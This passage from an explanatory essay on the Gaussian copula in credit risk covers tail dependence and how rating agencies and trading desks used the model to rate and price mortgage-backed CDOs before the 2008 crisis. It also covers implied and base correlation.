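| 0.1 | 0.015 | 1.5% | 0.40% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.065 | 0.7% | 3.7% | 0.69% | 0.009% |
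| 0.8 | 0.41 | almost 0 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1.1% |

In every row, the average loss is 2 percent of the loans. Raising ρ lowers the typical loss but makes rare large losses much worse. Between the first row and the second, the chance that the top tranche loses anything rises about 190-fold, from one in 28,000 to one in 146. Fitch's ten-year default rates allow 0.19 percent for AAA. If each loan's 2 percent risk covers ten years, the tranche would easily qualify with ρ at 0.1 and fail with ρ at 0.3. A rating analyst could therefore change the tranche's rating by changing ρ, without changing the estimated default risk of any loan.

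In the Gaussian copula, the borrowers' values follow a bell curve, but the losses on the pool do not. In *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, Vasicek (2002) works through the case of a lender whose loans each have a 1 percent chance of default, with ρ at 0.4. To survive 999 times in 1,000, the lender needs capital equal to 11.0 standard deviations of the loss. If the losses followed a bell curve, 3.1 would be enough. The lender must be able to absorb the loss of about 32 percent of the loans, compared with less than 10 percent under a bell curve. When ρ is above one half, the distribution of losses is U-shaped, with the most likely outcomes at the two ends. As ρ approaches 1, either all the loans default or none do.

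The formula allows for disasters, so the more precise criticism concerns how it links ordinary times to extreme ones.

### Tail dependence

Suppose that one borrower's value has fallen to a level it reaches only once in 100 periods. How likely is it that a second borrower's value is just as low? And what if the level is one in 1,000, or one in a million? Tail dependence is the limit of this probability as the level becomes more and more extreme:

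$$\lambda = \lim_{q \to 0} P\big(V_2 < N^{-1}(q) \,\big|\, V_1 < N^{-1}(q)\big).$$

For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero for every ρ below 1, as Sibuya proved in 1960. Even two borrowers with a ρ of 0.99 become independent in the limit. The dependence weakens well before that limit. With ρ at 0.7, if one value is more than 2 standard deviations below average, there is a 32 percent probability that the other is too. That probability drops to 17 percent at 3 standard deviations and 8 percent at 4. In a real panic, one would expect it to rise as the falls get larger, because the worst falls usually come from something that hits everybody.

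Other copulas don't have this property. Donnelly and Embrechts compare the Gaussian with the Gumbel copula, whose strength depends on a parameter θ and whose tail dependence is $2 - 2^{1/\theta}$. They drew 5,000 pairs of values from each. The single variables followed the same bell curve in both samples, and the linear correlation was about 0.7 in both. By the usual summary statistics the samples were almost the same, but their extremes were not:

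| Both values more than | Gaussian copula | Gumbel copula (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above average | 43 pairs | 70 pairs |
| 3 standard deviations above average | 1 pair | 5 pairs |

Counts as small as 1 and 5 could differ by luck, but an exact calculation shows the same pattern. Samples of this size contain on average about 37 pairs beyond 2 standard deviations with the Gaussian copula and 67 with the Gumbel copula, nearly twice as many. Beyond 3 standard deviations, the averages are 1.1 and 4.0, a ratio of between three and four. In the Gumbel copula with θ at 2, when the first value is extreme, the chance that the second is too stays at about 59 percent, however far out the level is.

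Donnelly and Embrechts looked at unusually high values, while defaults come from unusually low ones. This makes no difference for the Gaussian copula, which is symmetrical. The Gumbel copula has tail dependence only at the high end, so a modeller would have to reverse it to describe defaults. The Clayton copula has tail dependence at the low end, and the t copula has it at both.

Li's paper doesn't discuss tail dependence, though one of the copulas he lists does have it. This is a weighted average of independence and perfect dependence:

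$$C(u,v) = (1-\rho)\,uv + \rho \min(u,v).$$

The paper that made the Gaussian copula popular for this purpose also included an alternative, whose tail dependence equals the weight ρ.

Donnelly and Embrechts say the weakness is "categorically" not just theoretical, and cite the counts in their samples. For a loan with a 2 percent chance of default, the threshold is only about 2 standard deviations below average, which is nowhere near the limit, and for two such loans the choice of copula makes a difference of less than a factor of two. But a pool contains thousands of loans, and a senior tranche fails only when a large share of them default together. The choice of copula can then change the result by a factor of several hundred, as the comparison at the end of this section shows.

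### What else the model leaves out

A pool of 100 loans contains 4,950 pairs of borrowers, and the one-factor model gives them all the same ρ. This is what Salmon meant when he complained about reducing everything to one number. The Gaussian copula in general doesn't have this limitation, since Li's model can take a separate correlation for every pair. The simplification may do little harm if the user only needs the total loss. Vasicek tested his formula on a bank's portfolio of 479 loans that differed widely in size, length and default risk. He simulated their losses with 14 common factors and found that the formula with a single ρ fitted the tail of the results reasonably well. However, he compared the formula with a more detailed simulation, not with the bank's actual losses.

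Using a single number for all pairs is a more serious simplification for an ABS CDO. Its top tranche is in danger mainly from something that hits all the mortgage pools at once, such as the national downturn in the earlier example. A single number can't separate national influences from local ones, such as a shared employer, that link mortgages in the same town.

*A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk*, a 2007 working paper from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, lists further simplifications in the large-pool formula, which treats each default probability as fixed and known, and the loss on each defaulted loan as certain in advance. Neither assumption is realistic. According to J.P. Morgan's document, holders of ordinary senior bonds recovered an average of 51 cents on the dollar after a default, with a standard deviation of 25 cents. For mortgages, the two assumptions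 fail at the same time, because a fall in house prices makes default more likely and reduces what the lender gets for the house.

The assumption that $p$ is known matters because an error in $p$ affects all the loans together, like a bad draw of $Z$. If an analyst isn't sure whether the default probability is 2 percent or 6 percent, that doubt applies to every loan in the pool. A larger pool averages out the luck of individual loans, but it doesn't reduce this kind of error.

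The model is also static. Although Li's version produces default dates, a simulation draws all the random numbers at the start and converts them into dates. New information can't change those dates, and the correlation can't rise when markets begin to panic. Donnelly and Embrechts argue that letting the parameters vary over time doesn't solve this, since the model is still weakest in extreme conditions, when users need it most.

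Finally, $Z$ has no economic content. A user can set $Z$ to −3, but nothing in the formula connects that value to a rise in unemployment or a 20 percent fall in house prices. Donnelly and Embrechts think this makes stress testing harder, and they name the failure to model the American housing market properly as a major contributor to the crisis. Users can add the connection themselves, although the Gaussian copula gives them no reason to. Koziol, Schell and Eckhardt (2015) did so in *Credit risk stress testing and copulas*, a study of German banks. They gave each of 17 industries its own common factor and used past growth figures to work out how low each factor should fall in a slump like that of 2008 and 2009.

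### A higher ρ or a different copula

Defenders of the formula have a good reply to the criticism about tail dependence. The formula predicts terrible losses if ρ is high enough, as the table for the large pool showed. On this view, the shape of the Gaussian copula mattered little, and the damage came from people using values of ρ that were too low.

One way to test the reply is to compare the Gaussian copula with the t copula. The t copula adds a random multiplier to the one-factor model, which scales all the borrowers' values up or down together. When the multiplier is large, many borrowers fall below their thresholds at once. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how often this happens, and as it goes to infinity, the t copula becomes the Gaussian. The figures below are for the same large pool of loans, each with a 2 percent chance of default.

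| Model | Chance of losing over 10% of loans | Over 20% | Over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.1 | 0.40% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| t copula, 4 degrees of freedom, ρ = 0.1 | 5.5% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.45 | 5.0% | 1.7% | 0.11% |

The first two rows support the critics. With ρ unchanged, switching to the t copula makes a loss for the top tranche more than 400 times as likely. Donnelly and Embrechts believe that many companies would have stayed away from AAA-rated senior tranches if they had tested the prices with a Gumbel, Clayton or t copula. A difference this large makes their view plausible.

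The third row supports the copula's defenders. A Gaussian copula with ρ at 0.45 gives nearly the same chances of losses over 10 and 20 percent as the t copula, and a higher chance of losing more than half the loans. A company that had tested its tranches with this value would have had the same warning without new mathematics.

A higher ρ can only partly make up for the shape. If each loan has a 2 percent chance of default, no value of ρ raises the chance of losing over 20 percent of the pool above about 3.1 percent. Other patterns of default with the same average loss could bring it close to 10 percent, for instance if just over a fifth of the loans failed in one period out of ten and none failed in the others. In the earlier, less extreme downturn example, the top tranche lost money about 10 percent of the time, while a Gaussian copula with the same default correlation gives about 6 percent.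 A value of ρ that suits one tranche may also be wrong for another. Traders found that each tranche's market price implied a different ρ, and they worked around this with a method called base correlation.

Evidence from real loan portfolios is mixed. Koziol and colleagues cite Crook and Moreira (2011), who found that other copulas described defaults on a British bank's credit cards better than the Gaussian did, and Rosenberg and Schuermann (2006), who found that choosing between the Gaussian and t copulas had a fairly modest effect on risk. Koziol and colleagues also simulated a severe slump using the corporate loans that 17 large German banks held at the end of 2011. Expected losses rose from 1.9 percent of the loans to 3.2 percent with the Gaussian copula, 3.1 percent with a t copula and 3.0 percent with a Clayton copula, making the Gaussian slightly the harshest. In a milder scenario that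 hit only three industries directly, the order was reversed.

This result doesn't answer the criticism of the Gaussian copula, because a stress test assumes the slump has happened. Koziol and colleagues discarded every simulated outcome in which the stressed industries did not all fall far enough, then measured how bad the remaining outcomes were. Tail dependence mainly affects how often such a joint fall happens, which their method doesn't measure. But a credit rating depends on that frequency, because it grades how likely a tranche is to fail.

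The copula's shape and its parameter ρ are therefore separate sources of error, and how much the shape matters depends on how ρ is chosen. CreditMetrics took its correlations from stock market indices, which mostly reflect ordinary ups and downs. It then used the Gaussian copula to estimate how often many borrowers would default together, and because that copula has no tail dependence, the estimate was too low. An analyst who first estimated how many loans would fail in a nationwide housing slump, and how likely such a slump was, could have chosen ρ to match and corrected most of this error within the same formula. Those estimates would have required a realistic view of the housing market, which switching to a t copula would not have provided.

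## How rating agencies applied the model to mortgage securities

When the rating agencies began to grade ABS CDOs, they mostly carried over the values of ρ they already used for companies. They did not set ρ by estimating how many mortgages would fail in a nationwide housing slump. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2011) uses agency documents and 87 interviews to reconstruct how this happened. The agency staff interviewed had mostly worked on CDOs, so the paper covers the grading of CDOs more fully than the grading of the mortgage securities inside them.

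### One group for mortgages, another for CDOs

At each of the three agencies, one group of analysts graded mortgage-backed securities and another graded CDOs. The mortgage group at Standard & Poor's (S&P) graded each tranche by the size of the disaster it could survive. A AAA tranche had to survive a repeat of the Great Depression. Analysts started from the share of ordinary, prime mortgages that would default in those conditions and raised it for riskier loans. If the share was 10 percent for prime mortgages, it might be 40 percent for subprime loans with small down payments and little paperwork. A AAA tranche backed by a pool of those subprime loans then had to survive the default of 40 percent of the pool.

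This group didn't use the Gaussian copula or any other explicit model of default correlation. It relied instead on the disaster scenario, since many borrowers default together in a depression. The group also demanded extra protection for pools concentrated in one region. Lenders avoided this requirement by mixing mortgages from across the country.

The CDO group took the mortgage group's letter grades as given and treated each mortgage tranche much as it would treat a company's bond. It needed a value of ρ, an estimate of how much investors would recover after a default, and a default probability, which it derived from the grade. A computer program then simulated the pool's losses with a Gaussian copula. S&P released its program, CDO Evaluator, in November 2001. Fitch followed with Vector in July 2003 and Moody's with CDOROM in May 2004.

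This division of labour had a precedent, because CDO groups had always relied on their colleagues' ratings of corporate bonds. It also saved a great deal of work. The average ABS CDO in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample held about 150 securities. If each was backed by a few thousand mortgages, an analyst studying the loans directly would have had to examine several hundred thousand.

### Counting diversification twice

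Pooling averages out the risks specific to each borrower, as in the large-pool formula. A single company's bond carries a lot of this risk, because a fraud or a failed product can ruin the company even when the economy is doing well. An agency can therefore justify rating much of the debt backed by a pool of 100 companies' bonds higher than the average bond in the pool.

A mortgage-backed security is different because it is already a pool of thousands of loans. Pooling averages out most of the risks specific to individual loans, and the mortgage group has already allowed for this in its rating. The remaining risk is mainly what the loans share, above all the risk that house prices fall nationally. Combining 150 such securities does little to reduce it. Yet the CDO group raised the ratings again, as if it were pooling the bonds of 150 separate companies. MacKenzie argues that this counted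 the benefit of diversification twice.

Splitting the common factor of the one-factor model into two parts shows how large the error could be. Let borrower $i$ in mortgage pool $k$ have the value

$$V_{ik} = \sqrt{a}\,Z + \sqrt{b}\,Y_k + \sqrt{1-a-b}\,\varepsilon_{ik},$$

where $Z$ is the national housing market and $Y_k$ is something that affects only pool $k$, such as one lender's standards. Two loans in the same pool have a correlation of $a + b$, and two loans in different pools have a correlation of $a$. In a large pool the private luck $\varepsilon_{ik}$ averages out, so a tranche defaults if $\sqrt{a}\,Z + \sqrt{b}\,Y_k$ falls below some threshold. The correlation between tranches from two different pools is therefore

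$$\rho_{\text{tranche}} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ is 0.08 and $b$ is 0.02, the loans in each pool have a correlation of only 0.1, but the tranches have a correlation of 0.8, because four fifths of the shared risk in each pool is national. In this model, setting ρ at 0.3 for the tranches means assuming that only 30 percent of that shared risk is national and the rest is specific to each pool. That is hard to believe of pools that lenders had deliberately spread across the country.

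Before the crisis, people in the market often defended ABS CDOs by pointing out that US house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the Depression. If that could be relied on to continue, it was a reason to trust a mortgage security whose loans came from many regions. But a CDO added hardly any diversification beyond what those securities already had, so the argument gave no reason to think the CDO was safer than the securities in it.

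### Where the values of ρ came from

The CDO groups had little evidence for estimating ρ. Unlike companies, mortgage securities had no share prices to use as a stand-in, and they had rarely defaulted. The first tranched index of subprime securities, whose prices would have implied a value of ρ, began trading only in February 2007.

S&P used a ρ of 0.3 for two securities from the same sector, such as subprime mortgages, and 0.1 for securities from different sectors. MacKenzie's sources disagree about whether the agency was able to estimate these values from data. One interviewee said that S&P tried but had too few defaults to get a stable answer, and that it chose 0.3 partly for consistency with the value it already used for two companies in the same industry. A rule of thumb for corporate loans thus helped determine how safe subprime CDOs looked. In the 1990s, S&P had marked down the grades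 of all debts from any industry that made up more than 8 percent of a CDO's pool. When it adopted the Gaussian copula, it chose 0.3 for companies in the same industry partly because this tended to reproduce the old rule's results.

In 2001 a correlation of 0.3 seemed cautious for mortgage securities. Subprime securities then typically made up only 30 to 40 percent of an ABS CDO. A 2004 S&P study estimated that the average correlation between losses on pairs of US mortgage pools was 0.06 from 1995 to 2002, when house prices did not fall nationally. Critics of S&P's assumptions focused on the correlation of zero that it used for companies in different industries. MacKenzie found nobody who clearly foresaw that 0.3 would be dangerous for mortgages.

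The share of subprime securities in the pools then grew, and by 2004 they commonly made up three quarters or more of an ABS CDO. In a pool that is 35 percent subprime, about 12 percent of all pairs of holdings consist of two subprime securities. In a pool that is 75 percent subprime, about 56 percent do. The rating agencies should have re-examined their assumption about these pairs once it applied to so many more of them, but they didn't.

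Moody's started with a correlation of 0.22 between two subprime securities, based on past changes in its own ratings of such securities. Its analysts then used their judgement to raise that figure, adding 0.1 if both securities dated from the same year, as they often did. This brought the total to about the same level as S&P's.

Fitch relied on expert judgement and apparently set ρ at 0.55 for subprime securities, but MacKenzie doubts that this was stricter in practice. S&P's program originally simulated a CDO's whole life in one step, while Fitch's simulated it year by year. After each year, Fitch's program removed the securities that had defaulted and seems to have simulated the rest afresh. A slump in one year would then not make a slump in the next more likely, so extreme losses would be rarer in the simulation than the high ρ suggests.

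A simple example only partly supports this. In a large pool of securities, each has a 0.488 percent chance of default over three years. With ρ at 0.55, the chance that more than 30 percent of them default is about 0.13 percent in a single three-year step and about half that, 0.07 percent, in three separate annual steps. But with ρ at 0.3 and a single step, the chance is only 0.0045 percent, so Fitch's method would still have been stricter unless its other inputs were more lenient.

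This had little effect on the market because investors usually wanted ratings from two agencies, and S&P and Moody's each rated 85 to 95 percent of all CDOs. Fitch's share fell from around 65 percent before 2004 to around 15 percent in 2006 and 2007.

### What 0.3 made possible

Mezzanine ABS CDOs, which bought mortgage tranches rated around BBB, depended most on the low correlation value. Hardie and MacKenzie (2014) give an example in *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem*. In the original mortgage security, 81 percent is rated AAA and only 3 percent BBB, with 1 percent below that. In the CDO made from BBB tranches, 76 percent is rated AAA, including a super-senior tranche of 62 percent. A BBB tranche this thin tends to lose either nothing or everything, because once losses have used up the protection beneath it, further losses of 3 percent of the pool wipe it out.

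One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that mezzanine ABS CDOs would not have been viable if the agencies had used 0.5 instead of 0.3. The large-pool formula from the previous section can test this. Let $p$ be 0.488 percent, the chance of default over three years that S&P assumed for BBB asset-backed securities in 2006, and consider a senior tranche that loses money if more than 30 percent of the securities default. With ρ at 0.3, the fraction in the formula is

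$$\frac{0.837 \times (-0.524) + 2.584}{0.548} = 3.92,$$

and a standard normal variable exceeds 3.92 about once in 22,000 times. The next table repeats the calculation for higher values of ρ. As a rough yardstick, it compares the results with the three-year default rates that S&P assumed for asset-backed securities of each grade.

| ρ between the BBB securities | Chance that over 30% of them default | Best grade the senior tranche could earn | Assumed default rate for that grade |
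|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0045% | AAA | 0.008% |
| 0.5 | 0.087% | A | 0.088% |
| 0.8 | 0.43% | BBB | 0.488% |

The interviewee's claim looks plausible. An arranger made money by buying securities that paid BBB interest and selling tranches that paid AAA interest. If ρ is 0.5, the senior tranche is rated only A, so investors want more interest. If ρ is 0.8, the tranche has the same rating as the securities in the pool, so there is no reason to build the CDO.

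### The unpublished check

In about 2006, some CDO specialists at one of the agencies calculated what ρ between BBB mortgage tranches should be. They applied Vasicek's model to the mortgages and found that a ρ of 0.3 to 0.4 between mortgages fitted the usual ratings of mortgage tranches. They then distributed the simulated losses at random among many mortgage securities and recorded which BBB tranches defaulted together. The correlation between the tranches was around 0.8.

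The specialists did this out of curiosity. They thought their method simplistic, and ABS CDOs were not their responsibility at the time, so they never wrote it up. The story comes from recollections after the crisis, but the result is believable because the formula for $\rho_{\text{tranche}}$ gives the same answer whenever about four fifths of the shared risk is national. Around the same time, Goldman Sachs began to model ABS CDOs in a broadly similar way and also seems to have got much more pessimistic results than the standard method. MacKenzie could not establish whether this influenced the bank's decision in late 2006 to sell or hedge its mortgage holdings.

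The check weakens the case against the formula, because the specialists were using the simplest version of the Gaussian copula, and it produced a warning as soon as somebody applied it to the mortgages instead of the ratings. If misuse means making an error that a competent user would have avoided, this was misuse, at least by 2006.

The mortgage group's method would probably have produced a warning too. An agency could have merged all the mortgages behind a CDO into one pool and estimated what a depression would do to it. MacKenzie argues that most of the BBB tranches would have stopped paying, so that even the top of the CDO would have failed the test for AAA. No agency seems to have tried this. It would have needed an enormous amount of computing, and the agency would have had to repeat the calculation whenever the CDO's manager replaced some of the securities. Most of the AAA grades depended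 on switching from one method to the other halfway, because either method, applied all the way from the mortgages to the CDO, would have ruled them out.

Agencies were more careful with a similar product, the CDO squared made of corporate CDOs. It also has two layers, but the same group rated both. The group's analysts merged the companies' debts from all the underlying CDOs into one pool and ran the Gaussian copula on it. This counted diversification only once and showed when several of the CDOs held debts of the same company. The results left little profit for arrangers, and the market stayed far smaller than the one for ABS CDOs.

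MacKenzie takes the contrast as evidence that the division between groups mattered as well as the pursuit of fees, because agencies could have earned fees from lenient ratings here too. But the comparison is imperfect, because there are far fewer corporate debts than mortgages and most already had their own ratings, so analyzing the underlying debts took much less work.

### Was the error in p or in ρ?

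The default probabilities were also wrong, by much larger factors than ρ was. The table compares the three-year default rates that S&P assumed in CDO Evaluator in June 2006 with the share of US subprime securities from 2005 to 2007 that had defaulted by July 2009.

| Original grade | Assumed defaults over three years | Actual defaults by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
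| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

The periods don't match exactly, because the oldest securities had been able to default for more than four years and the newest for less than two. But that can't explain why BBB securities defaulted at 115 times the assumed rate. The mortgage group's depression test had held up much better for AAA tranches. Only one in 1,000 had defaulted by then, although the agencies had downgraded many more. Mezzanine CDOs held securities from near the bottom of the table.

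In the pool from the earlier example, raising only ρ from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the chance that the senior tranche loses money from 0.0045 percent to 0.43 percent. Raising only $p$ from 0.488 percent to 56 percent increases that chance to 86 percent. By this comparison, the formula mattered little, and the agencies' main error was that they badly underestimated how often BBB mortgage securities would fail.

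That reckoning relies too much on hindsight. The 56 percent is what happened in one severe slump, whereas $p$ is supposed to be an average over good times and bad. A high default rate in one slump is also just what a high ρ predicts from time to time. The formula gives the chance of an outcome at least as bad as the one that occurred:

| $p$ | ρ | Chance that 56% or more of the pool defaults |
|---|---|---|
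| 0.488% | 0.3 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 0.488% | 0.8 | 1 in 660 |
| 6.7% | 0.3 | 1 in 660 |

This outcome practically rules out the agencies' combination of inputs. Raising ρ to 0.8 makes the outcome about 4,000 times as likely, but so does leaving ρ alone and raising $p$ to 6.7 percent, and a single slump isn't enough to tell which correction is right. Thousands of securities defaulted, but they all depended on the same national housing market, so for estimating ρ they amount to nearly a single observation.

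Both inputs may have been wrong for the same reason. Suppose a national slump has a one-in-20 chance of happening, and that 56 percent of BBB securities default if it does and none default otherwise. The default probability is then 2.8 percent, nearly six times S&P's figure. The default correlation is 0.55, whereas a ρ of 0.3 implies less than 0.1. An analyst who ignores the slump will underestimate both the probability and the correlation. The mortgage group could have ignored it when grading the securities, and the CDO group could have done the same when choosing ρ, but only the choice of ρ involved the Gaussian copula.

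### Fees and the choice of assumptions

Arrangers paid for the grades and could take their business elsewhere, so the agencies may have kept ρ low on purpose. MacKenzie found no clear evidence that they saw the danger in ABS CDOs and ignored it for the sake of fees, and thinks habit and convenience are enough to explain why they used corporate methods. The US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* is more critical, concluding that competition for market share affected the grades and that by 2006 Moody's and S&P knew their grades for mortgage securities and CDOs were inaccurate. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because S&P had chosen 0.3 five years earlier, for much more varied pools, and fees better explain why it didn't revise that number than why it chose it.

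Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of rating shopping, in which an arranger picks the most lenient agency. In a sample of about 30,000 securities, those rated by only one agency were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008 than comparable securities with more ratings. Those rated only by S&P did worst. But only about 6 percent of the securities had a single rating, while more than 80 percent had two or three. The agencies also usually agreed with one another, so shopping can't explain most of the failures. The agencies didn't always follow their models either, as Griffin and Tang found when they compared AAA ratings with one agency's own calculations.

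Moody's change of method in 2004 offers a partial test of whether another model would have done better. Its older binomial method replaced a CDO's pool with a smaller number of imaginary assets that defaulted independently. This number, called the diversity score, was lower when the real assets were more alike. Strict requirements for the score had pushed CDO managers to buy securities from many sectors, and a pool made up almost entirely of subprime mortgages would have scored badly. Arturo Cifuentes, who helped design the older method, later made a rough calculation and thought the newer assumptions were more relaxed. He tentatively blamed them for the dismal record of ABS CDOs.

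Cifuentes was defending his own work, and Moody's gave the opposite reason for revising its methods. It said pools had become concentrated in mortgages and it wanted to capture the risk of many defaults at once. Still, the older method directly discouraged concentrated pools, while a Gaussian copula with a ρ of about 0.3 allowed them.

### How arrangers used the grades

Arrangers knew the agencies' methods and designed their CDOs around them. The agencies' CDO groups relied on letter grades, so two BBB securities from the same sector were nearly interchangeable in the calculation. But the one that the market considered riskier paid more interest, so arrangers could make the most money by filling the pool with the riskiest securities available at each grade.

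In *Lemons and CDOs*, Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012) compared the securities in 528 CDOs from 2005 to 2007 with a database of more than 84,000 asset-backed securities. The securities in CDOs had paid higher interest from the start, and their later downgrades were at least twice as severe as those of other securities with the same initial rating. Even after allowing for the interest rate and other visible features, the downgrades were 50 to 100 percent worse. This difference may partly reflect arrangers' inside knowledge and partly risks that nobody had measured.

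The default rate for an average BBB security understated the risk of the BBB securities that ended up in CDOs. The copula did not cause this flaw. Any model that used the ratings without adjustment would have had it, and arrangers would have had the same reason to exploit it.

CDOs also drove out the buyers of BBB tranches, the investors who had checked mortgage securities most carefully. Buyers of AAA tranches seldom looked at the loans, and one interviewee said arrangers could sell to them easily because they were "people who don't want to think". BBB buyers could ask for the records of individual loans, take up to a week to study them, and refuse to buy until the lender changed the pool. Some also had their own models of mortgage default. Many deals could not go ahead without BBB buyers, so they influenced which mortgages lenders could sell.

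That influence disappeared once CDOs started to buy the BBB tranches. The FCIC reports that Joe Donovan, a Credit Suisse banker, told a conference that nobody had wanted these securities, "So we created the investor." CDO managers could pay more than the traditional buyers because they only needed to sell the repackaged tranches at a profit. By 2006, CDOs were buying about 90 percent of new BBB subprime tranches, and the time for studying a pool had often shrunk to less than a day. Some managers tried to avoid lenders with a bad reputation, but they earned their fees by completing CDOs and had to buy enough tranches to do so.

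Careful analysis would also have been expensive. Hardie and MacKenzie describe Intex, a program that calculated how much each tranche of a deal would receive under a chosen rate of mortgage defaults. To analyse a CDO, a user had to run Intex on every mortgage security in the pool, and sometimes on other CDOs in the pool. They argue that this took more skilled labour and computing time than the interest on the highest tranches could pay for. They estimate that CDO managers' total fees from 2003 to 2007 were only 0.11 to 0.23 percent of the value of the CDOs. Few people had the money or time to do this analysis, so they used the grades instead.

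The extent of the damage from losing the careful buyers is less certain. MacKenzie calls it a plausible hypothesis that their disappearance helped lower lending standards. The FCIC reports that market participants saw a link between demand from CDOs and falling standards, and that the large investment firm PIMCO opted out as standards fell. Rising house prices and cheap credit also encouraged reckless lending, and CDOs were only one of several groups of buyers for the higher tranches of mortgage securities.

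### Where the losses fell

CDOs issued later failed faster. By the summer of 2009, about 30 percent of the ABS CDOs issued in 2005 had reached an event of default, which usually meant that the pool was no longer worth enough to cover the AAA-rated tranches. So had over 70 percent of those issued in the second half of 2006 and over 80 percent of those issued in 2007.

Much of the loss fell on the banks that had built them. The super-senior tranche was usually more than half of an ABS CDO, and it could pay only about a quarter of a percentage point more than the benchmark interest rate, or there would have been too little left for the tranches below. Few outside investors wanted it on those terms. Merrill Lynch and Citigroup therefore kept most of theirs, which was easier because capital rules treated AAA securities so favourably. Other banks passed the risk to AIG through credit default swaps.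 Benmelech and Dlugosz collected the write-downs that each company had announced by late 2008:

| Company | Write-downs on ABS CDOs | All crisis-related write-downs | Share from ABS CDOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | $34.1 billion | $55.4 billion | 62% |
| AIG | $33.2 billion | $66.9 billion | 50% |
| Merrill Lynch | $26.1 billion | $55.1 billion | 47% |
| UBS | $21.9 billion | $37.8 billion | 58% |

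These four companies account for more than half of the $218.2 billion that financial institutions worldwide wrote down on ABS CDOs. That total was about two and a half times what the same institutions wrote down on residential mortgage securities themselves. At Lehman Brothers, by contrast, ABS CDOs made up only $0.2 billion of the $9 billion written down by June 2008, so the agencies' models do not explain the most famous bankruptcy of the crisis.

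The pattern of losses suggests that the banks didn't understand how fragile the AAA ratings were. A bank that did would hardly have kept tens of billions of dollars' worth of these tranches. Individual bankers might have done so anyway to earn a bonus, but some of the purchases are hard to explain that way.

A group at Morgan Stanley that expected subprime mortgages to fail bought credit default swaps on $2 billion of BBB mortgage tranches. To cover the premiums, it sold swaps on about $16 billion of super-senior ABS CDO tranches between September 2006 and January 2007. The pools behind those tranches consisted largely of the same kind of BBB securities that the group was betting against. The trade made sense only if some BBB securities would default without most of the others following. When they defaulted together, Morgan Stanley lost about $9 billion. MacKenzie thinks the traders probably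 had no view about the correlation ρ and trusted the AAA grade. The bank's specialists in corporate CDOs would have recognised the trade at once as a giant bet on correlation, and the bank would not have allowed one of them to make it.

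## Why trading desks kept a model they distrusted

Investment banks' specialists in corporate CDOs used the Gaussian copula every day, though many thought it was a poor model. MacKenzie and Spears concluded that trading desks kept it because they depended on a model that other people accepted, and that a desk switching to a better model alone would have faced too many disadvantages.

### Running the model backwards

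A rating agency had to analyse a CDO only once or a few times, but a trading desk had to do it every night. In the early 2000s, banks began to sell single-tranche CDOs. These contracts gave a client the same returns as one tranche of a CDO, usually a mezzanine one, without anyone having to sell the other tranches. The pool was only a list of companies used to calculate the payments. The bank hedged its side of the contract with credit default swaps on each company, and had to keep adjusting them for five to ten years. According to MacKenzie and Spears's companion article, one bank needed more than forty hours to calculate its hedges by simulation. Some banks couldn't simply add computers, because air conditioning and the electricity supply in the City of London were limited. The Gaussian copula with one common factor ran much faster, so it became the usual choice.

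The desk also needed a value for ρ. Banks had used the correlation between companies' share prices, which was at best a rough substitute. In 2003 and 2004, J.P. Morgan and other banks created markets in standard tranches, each based on a fixed list of companies, typically 125. Many firms traded these index tranches, so their market prices were credible. A quant could now try different values of ρ until the model's price for a tranche matched the market's. That value of ρ is the tranche's implied correlation, a single number used for all 7,750 pairs of companies in a list of 125.

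The earlier pool of 100 loans, with a shared downturn one time in ten, shows what can go wrong. Suppose traders know exactly how these loans default and set fair prices for the three tranches. This table gives the values of ρ that a quant would infer from those prices using the large-pool formula.

| Tranche | Average loss | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (5 loans) | 2.3 loans | 0.41 |
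| Middle (15 loans) | 1.5 loans | 0.14 or 0.85 |
| Top (80 loans) | 1.2 loans | 0.54 |

All three tranches depend on the same loans, so they would give the same ρ if the Gaussian copula described the pool correctly. Their values differ because defaults in the pool depend on a downturn that either happens or doesn't, which produces a different pattern from the one the copula assumes. Traders called this difference the correlation skew. In real markets, too, the highest tranches always needed a higher ρ than the mezzanine ones.

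The copula's shape was one reason for the skew. Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009), in *Credit Models and the Crisis*, cite a test in which a copula with fatter tails reproduced all the tranche prices on one date with a single correlation. But market prices also reflected factors that no theory of default would predict. One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees explained that the model might give a super-senior tranche a premium of 0.03 percent a year. No investor would read the prospectus, hire a lawyer and get internal approval for so little, so the market paid about 0.10 percent, and the quant had to raise the correlation to match it.

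The middle tranche has two implied correlations because raising ρ first moves losses into it from the lowest tranche, and later moves them out to the top one. The same average loss therefore occurs at two values of ρ. If the market price had implied an average loss of much more than 2 loans, no value of ρ would have fitted. Nguyen and Chapovsky (2005), who worked at Merrill Lynch, noted that the price of a mezzanine tranche hardly depends on ρ, so a tiny change in the price can cause a very large swing in the implied correlation.

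Brigo and colleagues give an example from August 3, 2005. Ten-year insurance on the tranche of a European index that bore losses between 6 and 9 percent had a market premium of 0.82 percent a year. As they varied ρ from 0 to 1, the model gave premiums between 0.93 and 2.68 percent, so the tranche had no implied correlation.

### Base correlation

A team at J.P. Morgan proposed a way round this, which the bank published in March 2004. The loss on a tranche that bears losses between $A$ and $B$ is the difference between the losses on two larger tranches that both start from zero:

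$$\min(L,B) - \min(L,A).$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the whole pool. The average loss on a tranche that starts from zero always falls as ρ rises, so a given price corresponds to at most one value of ρ. The team called these values base correlations. In the example, the tranche covering the first 5 loans loses 2.3 on average, which gives a base correlation of 0.41. The tranche covering the first 20 loses 3.8 on average, which gives 0.54. The difference is 1.5, the correct average loss for the middle tranche.

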